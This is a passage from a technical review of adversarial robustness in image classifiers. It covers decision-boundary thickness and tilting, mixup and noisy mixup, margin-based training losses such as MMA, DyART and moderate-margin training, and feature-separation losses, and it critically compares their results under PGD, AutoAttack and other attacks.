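No label changes, and every adversarial example still works. Yang and colleagues' formula also requires the line to span both levels, which it does not do in the last column. After the second halving, g is only 0.64 at the picture, so a line from there to the boundary never reaches the level 0.75, and the measured thickness is just the length of that line. One can do the same to a neural network by dividing all its logits by a constant, which is called temperature scaling.

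This calculation changes the thickness without changing robustness, so a thicker boundary is not enough to make a classifier more robust. But thickness does limit the attacker if the classifier remains confident. When a linear classifier labels a picture correctly with g above 0.75, the score exceeds 1.95, and the picture must be farther from the boundary than the thickness. In the table, the second halving increases the thickness, but the classifier is no longer that confident.

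By the same reasoning, the margin of a support vector machine is a special case of thickness. A support vector machine is a linear classifier with the widest possible gap between the two classes, scaled so that the nearest training points on either side score +1 and −1. Yang and colleagues set α and β to the values of g at those points, about −0.46 and 0.46. The levels are then two units of score apart, and the thickness is 2/‖w‖₂, the width of the gap. Shrinking w can't thicken the boundary here, because the nearest points must keep their scores.

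They also prove a version for classifiers in general. It sets α to 0 and β to 1, takes x_s to be the boundary point nearest to x_r, and uses the smallest value over the data instead of the average. Every point on the line before the boundary then counts, however confident the classifier is there, and the result is the smallest input margin in the data set.

### Tilted boundaries

Thickness and distance can also shrink together. Suppose each input has two values, x₁ and x₂, and the training data are one point from each class, at (3, 0) and (−3, 0). A classifier with score x₁ puts both points at a distance of 3 from its boundary. A classifier with score x₁ + 10x₂ gives each point the same score as the first classifier does, because x₂ is zero at both points. But its weight vector has length √101, so the distance falls to 0.30 and the formula's thickness falls from 1.95 to 0.19.

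Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, proposed tilted decision boundaries as a general explanation of adversarial examples. Pictures occupy only a thin part of the space of possible inputs, and a boundary can separate the classes well there while tilting so far that it passes close to every picture. For linear classifiers, they showed that the strength of adversarial examples depends on the angle between the classifier's weights and those of a nearest-centroid classifier, which compares a picture with the average picture of each class. Tilting the boundary along a direction in which the data hardly vary can increase this angle to almost 90 degrees without affecting accuracy. In their experiments with support vector machines, strong regularisation (a penalty on large weights) brought the classifier close to the nearest-centroid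 solution, while weak regularisation let it overfit by tilting.

They offered this in place of the explanation that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear and have too many inputs. A worst-case change shifts the score more as the number of pixels grows, but the picture's own score grows too. When they enlarged handwritten digits from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200, the L2 change needed to fool a linear classifier on 99% of them rose from 4.6 to 31, which is about 0.16 per pixel in both cases. They also built two classes of pictures, with noise on the left half and a plain black or white right half, for which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples, because an attacker has to turn the right half visibly grey to cross its boundary.

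Yang and colleagues link thickness to tilting with a theorem about linear classifiers that give every training point a score of at least 1 on the correct side. They prove that, among such classifiers with weights of length u, the largest tilt away from the direction of the support vector machine cannot decrease as u grows. This is because multiplying the weights of the most tilted classifier by a number above 1 lengthens them without changing their direction, and every score remains at least 1. A thick boundary, which means short weights, therefore limits how far the boundary can tilt. A thin boundary need not be tilted, since doubling the weights of the support vector machine halves the thickness without changing the direction.

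A toy experiment in the same paper shows a network moving to a boundary close to the data. Yang and colleagues arranged two classes of points in the squares of a chessboard, with gaps of 0.6 between neighbouring squares, and padded them with noise to 100 dimensions. The network learned the chessboard pattern. When they then moved each square up or down by 0.05 in a third dimension, the network used that shift to separate the classes instead. As they increased the shift from 0.01 to 0.08, the network switched abruptly from one solution to the other. The new boundary was both thin and close to the data, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of thinness from that of closeness.

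### What the mixup theorem proves

Mixup trains a network on blends of two pictures and their labels. A blend of 70% of a cat picture and 30% of a truck picture gets the label "70% cat, 30% truck", so the network learns to change its confidence gradually between them. Yang and colleagues prove that, with two classes, a classifier that fits every possible blend exactly has the greatest boundary thickness in a minimax sense. When each classifier's boundary is measured between the two levels, a fixed distance 1/c apart, where it is thinnest, no other classifier has a thicker one.

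The proof uses a line between two pictures from different classes, on which g can take values from −1 to 1. This range consists of 2c bands of width 1/c. Since the bands share the line, at least one covers no more than 1/(2c) of it. A classifier whose confidence changes at a constant rate gives every band exactly this share, which is the most that any classifier can give its smallest band.

The theorem is much weaker as a statement about robustness, partly because it assumes an exact fit, which may not exist. For example, if three training points lie on a line with labels A, B and A, blends of the outer two must be labelled A even at the middle point, which is labelled B. Yang and colleagues say it is unclear whether an approximate fit comes close to the maximum thickness.

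They also point out that mixup's solution is not the only one. Confidence could fall from 1 to 0 along the line, return to 1 and fall to 0 again, all at a constant rate, and every band would still get the same share. But the first crossing would then be a sixth of the way along the line instead of halfway, so an adversarial example would be a third as far away.

The most serious limitation is that the theorem concerns lines between training pictures, whereas an attacker can move in any direction. For the earlier points at (3, 0) and (−3, 0), a classifier whose confidence rises linearly from 0 to 1 as x₁ + 10x₂ goes from −3 to 3 fits every blend of the two points perfectly. So does the same classifier with x₁ alone. Both reach the greatest thickness in the theorem's sense, but the first classifier's boundary is only 0.30 from each point, while the second's is 3 away. If mixup makes real networks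 more robust, it must be because of how they generalise away from those lines, which only experiments can establish.

### Thickness in trained networks

Yang and colleagues first trained several standard architectures on CIFAR-10 in three ways: without weight decay (a penalty that keeps weights small), with the usual weight decay, and with mixup. Mixup gave the thickest boundaries and training without weight decay the thinnest. They then tested the networks on CIFAR-10-C, a set of test images with 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur, noise and fog, and robustness followed the same order. The agreement across architectures is encouraging, but the experiment compared only three training methods and tested corruptions rather than adversarial attacks.

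In their second experiment, they used adversarial training on a ResNet-18, a fairly small convolutional network, at an L-infinity budget of 8/255. They varied one setting at a time: the learning rate, weight decay, an L1 penalty on the weights, early stopping, or cutout, which blanks out a square of each training picture. They tried two to four values of each and kept only networks with more than 90% accuracy on unaltered training pictures. All five forms of regularisation increased thickness. Networks with thicker boundaries had higher robust accuracy on test pictures and a smaller robust generalisation gap, which is robust accuracy on the training pictures minus that on the test pictures. The pattern held when they shortened training from 400 to 120 passes through the data and lowered the learning rate near the end.

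In these results, thickness and robustness rise together as regularisation increases, but regularisation might cause both. Once a linear classifier separates the training data, larger weights continue to reduce the cross-entropy loss. Doubling a score from 3 to 6 reduces the loss from 0.049 to 0.002 and halves the thickness without moving the boundary. Weight decay and early stopping both limit this growth in the weights, so they would thicken the boundary even if they improved robustness in some other way. Yang and colleagues also saw thickness drop whenever they reduced the learning rate in ordinary training, perhaps only because the network became more confident.

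In a third comparison, thickness predicted robustness better than margin did. Yang and colleagues could not compute the exact distance to the boundary, so they used the distance along the line to an adversarial example, which is the same as measuring thickness with β set to 1. The average distance did not separate more robust networks from less robust ones, whereas thickness with β at 0.75 separated them well. The smallest distance was close to zero for every network. The result changed suddenly when β was raised from 0.9 to 1.

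They take this as a reason to prefer thickness. But the two measurements use the same lines and differ only in whether they include the stretch where g is above β, so the useful information seems to be how confidence changes along the line, rather than where the boundary is. Both measurements also start from training pictures. An overfitted network can have large margins on those and small ones on new pictures, so a poor correlation between margin and test robustness is not surprising. Input margin still matters, because robust accuracy under the worst attack is, by definition, the share of test pictures that are correctly classified and have an input margin larger than the attack budget.

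### Noisy mixup

To thicken the boundary further, Yang and colleagues designed noisy mixup. Half the time, the training program replaces one picture in the blend with random pixel values labelled "NONE", an eleventh class. The network thus learns to lose confidence gradually between a picture and pure noise. Because the extra class might help by itself, they also trained a control network with the class but no blends of noise and pictures. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy for a ResNet-18, averaged over three runs. The black-box attack transfers adversarial examples from a ResNet-110 at 8/255, and PGD takes 20 steps.

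| | Unaltered | Corrupted | Black-box | PGD, 8/255 | PGD, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixup | 96.0% | 78.5% | 46.3% | 2.0% | 6.3% |
| Mixup with a separate noise class | 95.3% | 82.1% | 55.5% | 4.4% | 11.3% |
| Noisy mixup | 94.4% | 83.6% | 78.0% | 11.7% | 25.7% |

Noisy mixup produced thicker boundaries than mixup and improved every measure except accuracy on unaltered pictures. The control shows that blending adds to the effect of the extra class. For corrupted pictures, however, the extra class alone accounts for 3.6 of the 5.1 percentage points gained.

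Noisy mixup raised black-box accuracy from 46.3% to 78.0%, apparently the largest gain, mostly by making the network respond differently from the ResNet-110 on which the attacker prepared the examples. Black-box accuracy is therefore a poor measure of how rare adversarial examples are. Accuracy under PGD at the same budget was only 11.7%, so at least 66% of the test pictures have an adversarial example within the budget that the transferred attack missed.

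The rise from 2.0% to 11.7% under PGD is better evidence, although the standard deviation across runs was 3.3 points. The 11.7% is still only an upper bound on robust accuracy, because it comes from a 20-step attack and the evaluation did not include AutoAttack or an attack designed for the extra class. Even at face value, it is low for its time. Madry and colleagues' adversarially trained network, published two years earlier, has a robust accuracy of 44.04% on the RobustBench leaderboard at the same perturbation budget. Models in *Fantastic Robustness Measures* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023), trained with methods from 2020 or earlier, reached up to 65% under a 10-step PGD attack, in some cases with extra training data.

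Noisy mixup lowers accuracy on unaltered pictures less than adversarial training does. On CIFAR-100, Yang and colleagues measured 72.2% with noisy mixup and 57.6% with adversarial training. But noisy mixup's robust accuracy at 8/255 was only 1.5%, compared with 0.0% for mixup. Someone mainly worried about blur or fog might reasonably choose noisy mixup, but it is a weak defence against an attacker with white-box access.

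### A larger test of thickness as a predictor

Yang and colleagues changed one setting at a time around a single recipe. Kim and colleagues trained 1,344 networks on CIFAR-10, combining three architectures, four training methods and six other choices such as batch size and extra data. They compared 17 measures, including thickness, with the robust generalisation gap at 8/255. Their main statistic, Kendall's τ, compares the networks in pairs. It is −1 if the network with the thicker boundary has the smaller gap in every pair, and 1 if it has the larger gap in every pair.

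Over all the networks, thickness did not predict the gap (τ = −0.02), but the correlation was strong among networks with standard adversarial training. Kim and colleagues warn of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within each group disappears or reverses in the combined data. The normally trained networks probably contribute to it here. They have almost no robust accuracy on training or test pictures, so their gaps are close to zero, however thin their boundaries are. Consistent with this, τ was −0.50 among the networks with low loss on attacked pictures. Thickness correlated modestly with robust accuracy itself over all networks (τ = 0.32), in the direction that Yang and colleagues had claimed.

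Thickness can thus help to compare networks trained with the same adversarial recipe, for example when choosing how much regularisation to use, but it is a poor basis for claiming that one kind of defence is better than another. Other measurements predicted the gap better. When Kim and colleagues measured the probability margin (the network's confidence in the true class minus its highest confidence in any other class) on attacked training pictures, it had a τ of 0.79 with the gap. The networks that were most confident about those pictures tended to lose the most robustness on new ones. This again suggests that thickness predicts overfitting largely because it reflects confidence on the training data.

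Neither paper trained a network to increase thickness directly; Yang and colleagues left that to future work. The rescaling example shows that such a loss would have to prevent the network from increasing thickness simply by lowering its confidence everywhere. Losses that act on input margin avoid this shortcut.

### Distances in many directions

Paiton and colleagues measured the distance to the boundary itself, which rescaling the logits cannot change. For each picture, they searched for nearby boundary points and found 50 directions at right angles to one another. They then tried 100 random combinations of these directions and found that the boundary was usually not much farther away in between. The distance grew slowly and smoothly as they added directions, mostly over the first few.

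A single flat, tilted boundary is too simple to explain the 50 directions. In a linear two-class classifier, every direction at right angles to w runs parallel to the boundary, so an attacker who has already used w has no orthogonal direction left that crosses it. A linear classifier with ten classes has nine boundaries around the correct class and therefore at most nine orthogonal directions that cross one, so 50 are possible only if the boundary curves.

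Adversarial training moved the boundary away from the pictures and also flattened it, most strongly near them. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability*, a 2019 paper, conjectures that adversarial training removes the boundary's tilt along directions in which the data vary little. The attacked pictures fit this idea, since some ships that the adversarially trained network mistook for cars had acquired wheel-like shapes, but Paiton and colleagues did not measure tilt.

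The training method affected distance and curvature much more than the architecture did. With normal training, a ResNet-50 and the much larger WideResNet-70-16 had similar distances to the boundary. With adversarial training, the larger network's boundary was somewhat farther away. Paiton and colleagues trained each CIFAR-10 network only once, and argued from repeated runs on handwritten digits that chance differences between runs are small. They also had to discard boundary points with impossible pixel values, leaving as few as 40% of the random directions for the normally trained network.

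## Do training losses that move the boundary away from the data work?

Computing the exact distance from a picture to a large network's boundary is not feasible during training, so losses that act on the input margin all approximate it. The approximation that takes the least compute uses one gradient, measured at the picture. Methods that take more compute run an attack to find a nearby boundary point and then train the network on that point.

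### Estimating the distance from one gradient

Elsayed, Krishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification*, proposed the cheap version. For a picture x with true class y, write s(x) for the logit of class y minus the logit of some other class. The boundary between the two classes is where s = 0. For a small change δ, a first-order expansion gives

s(x + δ) ≈ s(x) + ∇s(x)·δ.

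The right-hand side is zero when ∇s(x)·δ = −s(x). This is the condition for a linear classifier, with the gradient ∇s(x) in place of the weights w, so the rule for linear classifiers gives the estimated distance in the L-p norm:

d(x) = s(x) / ‖∇s(x)‖_q,

where 1/p + 1/q = 1. The estimate is negative if the network misclassifies the picture. The large-margin loss for this pair of classes is

max(0, γ − d(x)),

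where γ is the target distance. A correctly classified picture adds nothing to the loss once its estimate exceeds γ. A misclassified one adds γ plus the estimated distance back to the boundary. Elsayed and colleagues combined the wrong classes by taking the sum or the largest value, and added a little cross-entropy. They also applied the formula to hidden layers, using the gradient with respect to the layer's activations, which gives an estimate of the feature margin.

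Multiplying every logit by ten multiplies both s and its gradient by ten, so the estimate does not change. But it relies on the slope at the picture, and the slope may be different on the way to the boundary. Suppose that the input is a single number x and the score is tanh(kx), an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1 and crosses zero at x = 0. At x = 0.3 the boundary is 0.3 away, whatever the value of k:

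| k | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score at x = 0.3 | 0.29 | 0.91 | 0.995 | 0.99999 |
| Slope at x = 0.3 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.099 | 0.0005 |
| Estimated distance | 0.32 | 1.0 | 10 | 2,034 |
| Actual distance | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

With k = 10, the curve has nearly levelled off at x = 0.3, and the estimate is more than thirty times too large. Training can therefore reduce the loss by flattening the score around a picture without moving the nearest adversarial example. In one dimension the gradient still points along the line to the boundary, so FGSM with a budget above 0.3 would succeed. With 3,072 input values, a nearly flat score can also make harmful directions harder for a gradient attack to find, and measured robust accuracy may then rise even though the boundary has not moved.

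Differentiating the loss exactly, however, requires second derivatives, which take a lot of memory, so Elsayed and colleagues treated the denominator as a constant when updating the weights. (They found little difference in accuracy on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits.) With the denominator held constant, each update directly rewards only a higher s(x), though it can still flatten the score as a side effect. In the table, increasing k from 10 to 20 raises the score slightly and the estimate two-hundredfold. Pictures around which the score is already flat also produce the largest updates, because the score is divided by a small slope.

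On CIFAR-10, γ was between 5,000 and 20,000, while the average estimate at the input was about 100 on test images, so the penalty can hardly ever have reached zero.

The tests of the large-margin network used only FGSM and its iterative version. At a budget of 0.1 on ImageNet, the network kept 44% accuracy under white-box FGSM, compared with 33% for an ordinary network. On MNIST, it kept 90% against examples transferred from an ordinary network, compared with 67%. An attack that leaves an undefended ImageNet network with 33% accuracy is too weak to be good evidence of robustness, and AutoAttack later gave very different results for this loss.

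### Training on the boundary point

Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *MMA Training*, used an attack to find the boundary instead. Let δ* be the smallest change that takes a picture x to the boundary, where the logit margin is zero. If an update to the weights makes the logit margin at x + δ* positive, the network classifies that point correctly and the boundary has moved past it. They prove that, if δ* is unique and the step size is suitable, reducing the loss at x + δ* increases the input margin. Ordinary gradient descent can therefore increase the input margin if the training program can find δ*.

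The ideal max-margin adversarial (MMA) training loss adds max(0, d_max − d(x)) for each correctly classified picture, where d(x) is now the true input margin, and an ordinary classification loss for each misclassified one. In practice, MMA training minimises the cross-entropy at x + δ* for every correctly classified picture with a margin below d_max. To find δ*, it runs PGD with the picture's last recorded margin as the budget, then does a binary search along the line through the picture and the PGD result for the point where the label changes. MMA training is thus adversarial training with a separate budget for each picture, equal to its current margin.

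Adversarial training with a fixed perturbation budget ε does not always increase the margin. It raises a lower bound on a picture's margin when ε is smaller than that margin, but only an upper bound when ε is larger. For example, if the boundary is 0.02 from a picture and ε is 0.05, an update can reduce the worst loss within 0.05 yet leave the worst perturbed version misclassified and move the boundary closer than 0.02.

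Ding and colleagues found signs of this in trained networks. After adversarial training on CIFAR-10 with a fixed L2 budget of 2.5, 37.8% of 500 sampled training images had a margin below 0.05, compared with 20.4% after MMA training. After adversarial training with a fixed L-infinity budget of 24/255, the network classified 10.90% of unaltered test images correctly, about the rate of guessing. When the budget instead grew from zero over the first 50 passes through the data, accuracy was 58.36%.

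Here too, the loss around each picture became too flat when training included no additional loss on unaltered pictures, and this made PGD less effective at finding δ*. Ding and colleagues therefore gave ordinary cross-entropy on unaltered pictures a third of the total weight, which made the loss steeper again. They also ran SPSA, a gradient-free attack, on 100 test pictures and found no adversarial examples that PGD had missed.

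In the MMA paper's tests, each picture faced up to 320 PGD attacks, most of them transferred from other networks. Against perturbations of up to 8/255, MMA training with d_max at 32/255 kept 47.18% accuracy, about the same as the 46.47% for adversarial training at 8/255. Against perturbations of up to 16/255, MMA training kept 18.91% and adversarial training 12.33%. This suggested that MMA training was the better choice when the attacker's perturbation limit is unknown, but the advantage disappeared in a later comparison using AutoAttack.

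### Why pictures compete for distance

Moving the boundary away from one picture can bring it closer to another. If a cat picture is at 0 on a line and a truck picture is at 1, with the boundary at 0.5, moving the boundary to the right adds to the cat's margin and takes the same amount from the truck's. A network can bend its boundary, so one picture's gain need not equal the other's loss, but the network uses the same weights for every picture, so an update made for one affects the others.

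Xu, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness*, measured how often adversarial training moves the decision boundary closer to a picture. They trained a ResNet-18 for one adversarial step on a batch of pictures and calculated whether the boundary was moving towards or away from each correctly classified picture in that same batch. It moved closer to 28.8% of the pictures with a margin below 8/255 when the network had previously had only normal training, and to 29.4% when it was already partly robust.

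Their own method, Dynamics-Aware Robust Training (DyART), adds a penalty for each correctly classified picture to the ordinary cross-entropy. If R is the picture's margin, the penalty is

h(R) = (1/α) exp(−αR) for R < r₀, and 0 otherwise.

Because h falls more steeply at small R, enlarging a small margin reduces the loss more than enlarging a large one by the same amount. This preference is mild at the published CIFAR-10 settings. With α = 3 and r₀ = 16/255, the slope of h is −1 at the boundary and −0.83 at the cut-off, so an image at the boundary gets only 1.2 times the weight of one at the cut-off.

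DyART finds the boundary by running FAB, the minimal-change attack in AutoAttack, for 20 iterations. FAB repeats the linear estimate of the distance from new points, staying close to the original picture. An exact search would have to consider the boundary with every other class, so Xu and colleagues replaced the highest wrong logit with a smooth combination of all the wrong logits. This "soft" boundary is never farther from the picture than the real one. Because the margin exists only for correctly classified pictures, DyART starts with ten passes of normal training, called the burn-in.

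The program also needs to know how the margin R changes with the weights θ. If φ is the logit margin and x̂ the nearest boundary point, Xu and colleagues prove that

∇_θ R = ∇_θ φ(x̂) / ‖∇ₓ φ(x̂)‖_q.

When a small update raises the logit margin at x̂, the boundary moves by that increase divided by the slope at x̂. In the tanh example with k = 10, the slope at the boundary is 10, so adding a small constant c to the score moves the boundary by c/10. The estimate of Elsayed and colleagues uses the slope at the picture instead, so it would rise by about 10c, about 100 times the distance the boundary actually moves.

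Xu and colleagues trained a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 with each of several methods and tested every resulting model with AutoAttack. The table includes TRADES, a variant of adversarial training with separate loss terms for accuracy and robustness.

| | Unaltered | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 85.65% | 71.24% | 53.20% | 16.12% |
| TRADES | 82.92% | 70.68% | 54.28% | 21.59% |
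| MMA training | 83.22% | 64.42% | 44.02% | 13.78% |
| DyART | 85.55% | 71.73% | 54.69% | 20.79% |

MMA training is nine points behind adversarial training at 8/255 and also trails at 16/255. Gradient masking is probably not the main reason, because MMA training's 44.02% is only three points below what Ding and colleagues measured with PGD. Adversarial training changed more, rising from 46.47% to 53.20% even though the attack was stronger. Xu and colleagues used early stopping and averaged the weights over the course of training, which may have helped adversarial training more than MMA training.

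DyART's lead over adversarial training, 1.5 points at 8/255, is small but well above the variation between runs, which was under 0.2 points. DyART loses almost no ordinary accuracy. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, it scored 18.02% and adversarial training 16.46%. The boundary also moved closer to fewer of the pictures with a margin below 4/255. For one step on the normally trained network, their share fell from 29.2% to 15.3%. With synthetic training images added, DyART reached 63.89% on CIFAR-10, still about ten points below the best network on RobustBench.

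### Adding DyART's parts one at a time

DyART differs from the large-margin loss in several ways. In *Does simple trump complex?*, Brooks, Davel and Mouton (2025) tried to find out which differences matter by adding parts of DyART to the large-margin loss and training VGG-16, an older convolutional network, on CIFAR-10. To keep the comparison fair, they left out DyART's weight averaging and synthetic images. They applied the large-margin loss only at the input and only to the highest-scoring wrong class.

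They attacked each network at 8/255 with the full AutoAttack and with APGD-CE, its version of PGD that uses the cross-entropy loss. For each method, the table shows the network that did best under APGD-CE.

| Training loss | Unaltered | APGD-CE | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy only | 89.24% | 0% | 0% |
| Large-margin | 87.35% | 14.29% | 0% |
| Large-margin, burn-in | 86.44% | 27.64% | 0% |
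| Large-margin, burn-in, exponential penalty, weight 25 | 85.15% | 26.78% | 0% |
| Large-margin, burn-in, exponential penalty, weight 1,000 | 83.60% | 49.26% | 0.13% |
| Large-margin, distance from FAB | 85.24% | 5.40% | 0% |
| Large-margin, distance from FAB, soft boundary | 85.26% | 25.70% | 0% |
| DyART | 72.81% | 33.52% | 33.24% |

AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of the network trained with the large-margin loss and a heavily weighted exponential penalty to 0.13%, so almost every picture had an adversarial example within the budget. APGD-CE missed about half of these. Judged by APGD-CE alone, this loss would be the best defence in the table, beating DyART by almost 16 points while keeping far more ordinary accuracy.

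Very large logits are a likely cause, though Brooks and colleagues did not test this. With the denominator held constant, a heavy penalty mostly increases the logit margin, and very large margins make the gradient of the cross-entropy vanish. AutoAttack's other attacks do not depend on that gradient. Choosing the network that did best under a gradient attack may also have contributed, because it favours networks with misleading gradients.

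Brooks and colleagues conclude that a burn-in and a heavier penalty on small margins make networks more robust, and that a more accurate distance does not necessarily help. Apart from DyART's own result, their evidence comes from testing networks with practically no robustness against APGD-CE. The burn-in nearly doubled accuracy under APGD-CE, but accuracy under AutoAttack stayed at 0%. The shape of the exponential penalty probably made little difference even under APGD-CE, since at DyART's settings its slope is close to that of the hinge it replaced. Networks trained with the two penalties scored almost the same at a weight of 25, and accuracy jumped when the weight was raised fortyfold. The low APGD-CE score with FAB may even be a good sign, if the more accurate distance left less to gain from flattening.

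The paper's last conclusion is that calculating the margin's gradient accurately greatly improves robustness. This is plausible, since DyART is the only method in the table that does so and the only one that withstood AutoAttack. But the paper doesn't test DyART without the accurate gradient while keeping everything else the same. Another DyART network, chosen for its accuracy on unaltered images, scored 84.89% on unaltered images and 0.01% under AutoAttack, so an accurate gradient is not enough for robustness. The comparison also omits ordinary adversarial training, so it doesn't show whether DyART's 33.24% is good for a VGG-16.

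Fidel, Bitton and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness via Stochastic Regularization of Neural Activation Sensitivity*, flattened the loss by adding noise to each picture, during training only, and penalising the resulting changes in the network's activations. A second penalty, on the gradients of the logits, was meant to push the boundary away from the data. They tested the network with several L2 attacks, including one without gradients, but not with AutoAttack. At an L2 budget of 3 on CIFAR-10, it kept 73% accuracy under white-box PGD but only 53% against PGD examples transferred from an undefended network. At a budget of 10, the figures were 67% and 22%. The transferred examples were more effective at both budgets, which is a warning sign of gradient masking. The PGD attack was also weak, since it left the undefended network with 29% accuracy at a budget of 3.

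### When the margin is too large

Widening the margin can reduce accuracy on unaltered pictures. When Ding and colleagues doubled the maximum perturbation used in adversarial training from 8/255 to 16/255, this accuracy fell from 85.14% to 68.86%. Robust accuracy at 8/255 did not improve (46.47% before and 46.09% after). It improved only against larger perturbations, rising from 12.33% to 22.73% at 16/255.

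Part of the reason is geometric. The margins of two pictures with different labels cannot add up to more than the distance between them, because the straight line from one to the other has to cross a boundary. *Towards the Desirable Decision Boundary by Moderate-Margin Adversarial Training* (Liang, Qian and colleagues, 2022) argues that a uniform budget is too large for pictures near the boundary, because their attacked versions land among ordinary pictures of another class. A network that learns to give the attacked versions their original label starts to misclassify the ordinary pictures around them.

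Moderate-margin training therefore varies the budget. It does not attack misclassified pictures at all. Correctly classified ones get a budget of 5/255, 10/255 or 15/255, depending on how far they are from the boundary. The loss on an attacked picture x′ is

−log p_y(x′) − log(1 − max p_k(x′)),

where the maximum is over the wrong classes k. A further term, the squared difference between the network's logits on the unaltered picture and those of a teacher network, keeps the boundary close to the teacher's. The teacher is a network with adversarial training at 6/255.

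Liang and colleagues describe measuring each margin with DeepFool, an attack that repeats the linear estimate until the label changes. In their experiments, however, they saved time by sorting the pictures by their largest logit, with cut-offs at 2 and 6. Pictures with larger margins tended to have larger top logits, but the two are only loosely related, because adding the same constant to all ten logits changes the largest one without moving any boundary.

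On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 had 48.49% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 with moderate-margin training and 47.67% with adversarial training. Accuracy on unaltered pictures was 85.32% and 83.50%. The lead in robust accuracy was 2.9 points under 20-step PGD but only 0.8 under AutoAttack, which is a stronger attack. The best checkpoint of each network was also chosen by its robust accuracy on the test pictures, so the 0.8-point lead is hard to rely on. The improvement in ordinary accuracy is more convincing, but the teacher and the modified loss also contributed to the results, so they can't be attributed to the varying budgets alone.

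In DyART, Xu and colleagues give priority to the pictures nearest the boundary because they are the easiest to attack, while in moderate-margin training, Liang and colleagues attack those pictures less because defending them lowers accuracy too much elsewhere. Both methods did slightly better than adversarial training under AutoAttack, by 1.5 and 0.8 points on different networks. Because these gains are small and the methods differ in several other ways, the results do not show which treatment is right.

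## Does separating features or softening the outputs help?

DyART and similar methods search for the decision boundary and try to move it away from the data. Many other losses don't measure distance in input space. Some spread the classes apart in feature space, where each picture is represented by a vector z of values computed by one of the network's later layers. Others change how confident the outputs are. Both kinds take far less computation than running an attack at every training step. Several networks trained this way had high robust accuracy in their developers' tests but almost none under stronger attacks.

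### Losses that spread the classes apart

Mustafa, Khan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Defense by Restricting the Hidden Space of Deep Neural Networks*, gave each class j a centre w_j in feature space, which the network learns during training. For a picture of class y, with k classes in all, their prototype conformity loss is

‖z − w_y‖ − (1/(k−1)) Σ_{j≠y} ( ‖z − w_j‖ + ‖w_y − w_j‖ ).

The loss is small when a picture's features are near the centre of their class and far from the other classes' centres, and when the centres are far from one another. Mustafa and colleagues added it to the cross-entropy at several depths of a ResNet-110. Under their PGD attack on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 27.23% with the loss at three depths and 13.56% with it only at the deepest.

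Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness*, fixed the centres before training. In their Max-Mahalanobis centre (MMC) loss, every centre μ_j has the same length, 10 in the main experiments, and the directions make the smallest angle between any two centres as large as possible. The loss is half the squared distance from a picture's features to the centre of its class,

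½ ‖z − μ_y‖².

Cross-entropy only compares logits, so it lets the features of a class spread out, while the MMC loss packs them together. Pang and colleagues expected dense features to help because earlier work had found that robust training needs more data than ordinary training, and each point in a dense region has many training examples nearby. This argument is weak because packing the features together adds no training data, and an attacked picture's features may land outside the dense region.

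Contrastive losses compare pictures with each other instead of with centres. Wang, Nayyem and Rakin (2024), in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks Through Supervised Contrastive Learning*, used two of them. For a picture i and another picture p of the same class, the supervised contrastive loss is

−log [ exp(sim(zᵢ, z_p)/τ) / Σₐ exp(sim(zᵢ, zₐ)/τ) ],

averaged over all such p. Here sim is the cosine of the angle between two feature vectors, a runs over all the other pictures in the training batch, and τ controls how strongly the loss concentrates on the most similar ones. The margin version adds max(0, 0.5 − sim) for pairs from the same class and max(0, sim − 0.1) for pairs from different classes, so a pair stops contributing once it is similar or different enough.

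### From feature distance to input distance

An attacker changes pixels, so a large feature margin only helps if small pixel changes cannot move the features far. Suppose that changing the input by a distance d never moves the features by more than K·d. If a picture's features are a distance D from the decision boundary in feature space, the attacker has to move them at least that far, and therefore has to change the input by at least

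D/K.

Increasing D raises this guarantee only if K grows by a smaller factor. For example, a network with D = 4 and K = 40 has a guaranteed input margin of 0.1. Doubling all the features gives D = 8 and K = 80, so the guarantee is still 0.1. If we also halve the weights that turn features into logits, every output stays the same, and so does every adversarial example.

This kind of scaling can lower the prototype conformity loss. When every picture's features lie exactly on their centre, the loss is minus twice the average distance between centres, so doubling all the features and centres makes it twice as negative. The MMC loss prevents this by fixing the centres, and contrastive losses prevent it because they don't depend on the length of the feature vectors.

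But K can still be large. Suppose the input is a single number, with one training picture at −0.3 and one from the other class at 0.3, and their centres are at −10 and 10. The feature 10·tanh(1000(x − 0.29)) maps each picture to within a ten-millionth of its centre, so the MMC loss is practically zero. The boundary is at x = 0.29, only 0.01 from the second picture. The feature margin is 10, but K is 10,000, so the guaranteed input margin is 0.001.

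For CIFAR-10, the ten MMC centres are about 14.9 apart, so features exactly on a centre are about 7.45 from the boundary with any other class. Guaranteeing an L2 input margin of 0.5 would require K to be at most 14.9, but the MMC loss does not measure or limit K.

Mustafa and colleagues state a version of this condition. They argue that a classifier is guaranteed to be robust if no permitted change moves a picture's features by more than λ and the closest features of different classes are more than 2λ apart. This is sound for a classifier that picks the class with the nearest features, but their loss increases the distance between classes without controlling λ, which can grow along with it.

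### What AutoAttack found

Mustafa and colleagues reported 27.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 for their loss alone and 46.7% with adversarial training, at an L-infinity budget of 0.03. Their PGD attack took ten steps of a tenth of the budget each. This limits each input value's total movement to the budget, so the attack has little room to reverse an early step in the wrong direction. They checked for three of the usual warning signs of obfuscated gradients and found none.

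Pang and colleagues tested more carefully, adapting PGD to their loss so that it pushed features away from the correct centre or towards another class's centre. After 50 steps at 8/255, the untargeted version reduced accuracy to 24.8%, compared with 3.6% for a network trained with cross-entropy. They also ran the gradient-free attack SPSA and took its results as evidence against gradient masking. As they raised the number of samples per step from 128 to 4,096 and then 8,192, accuracy fell from 57% to 41% and then 37%. It was still falling at the largest setting, so SPSA had probably not reached full strength.

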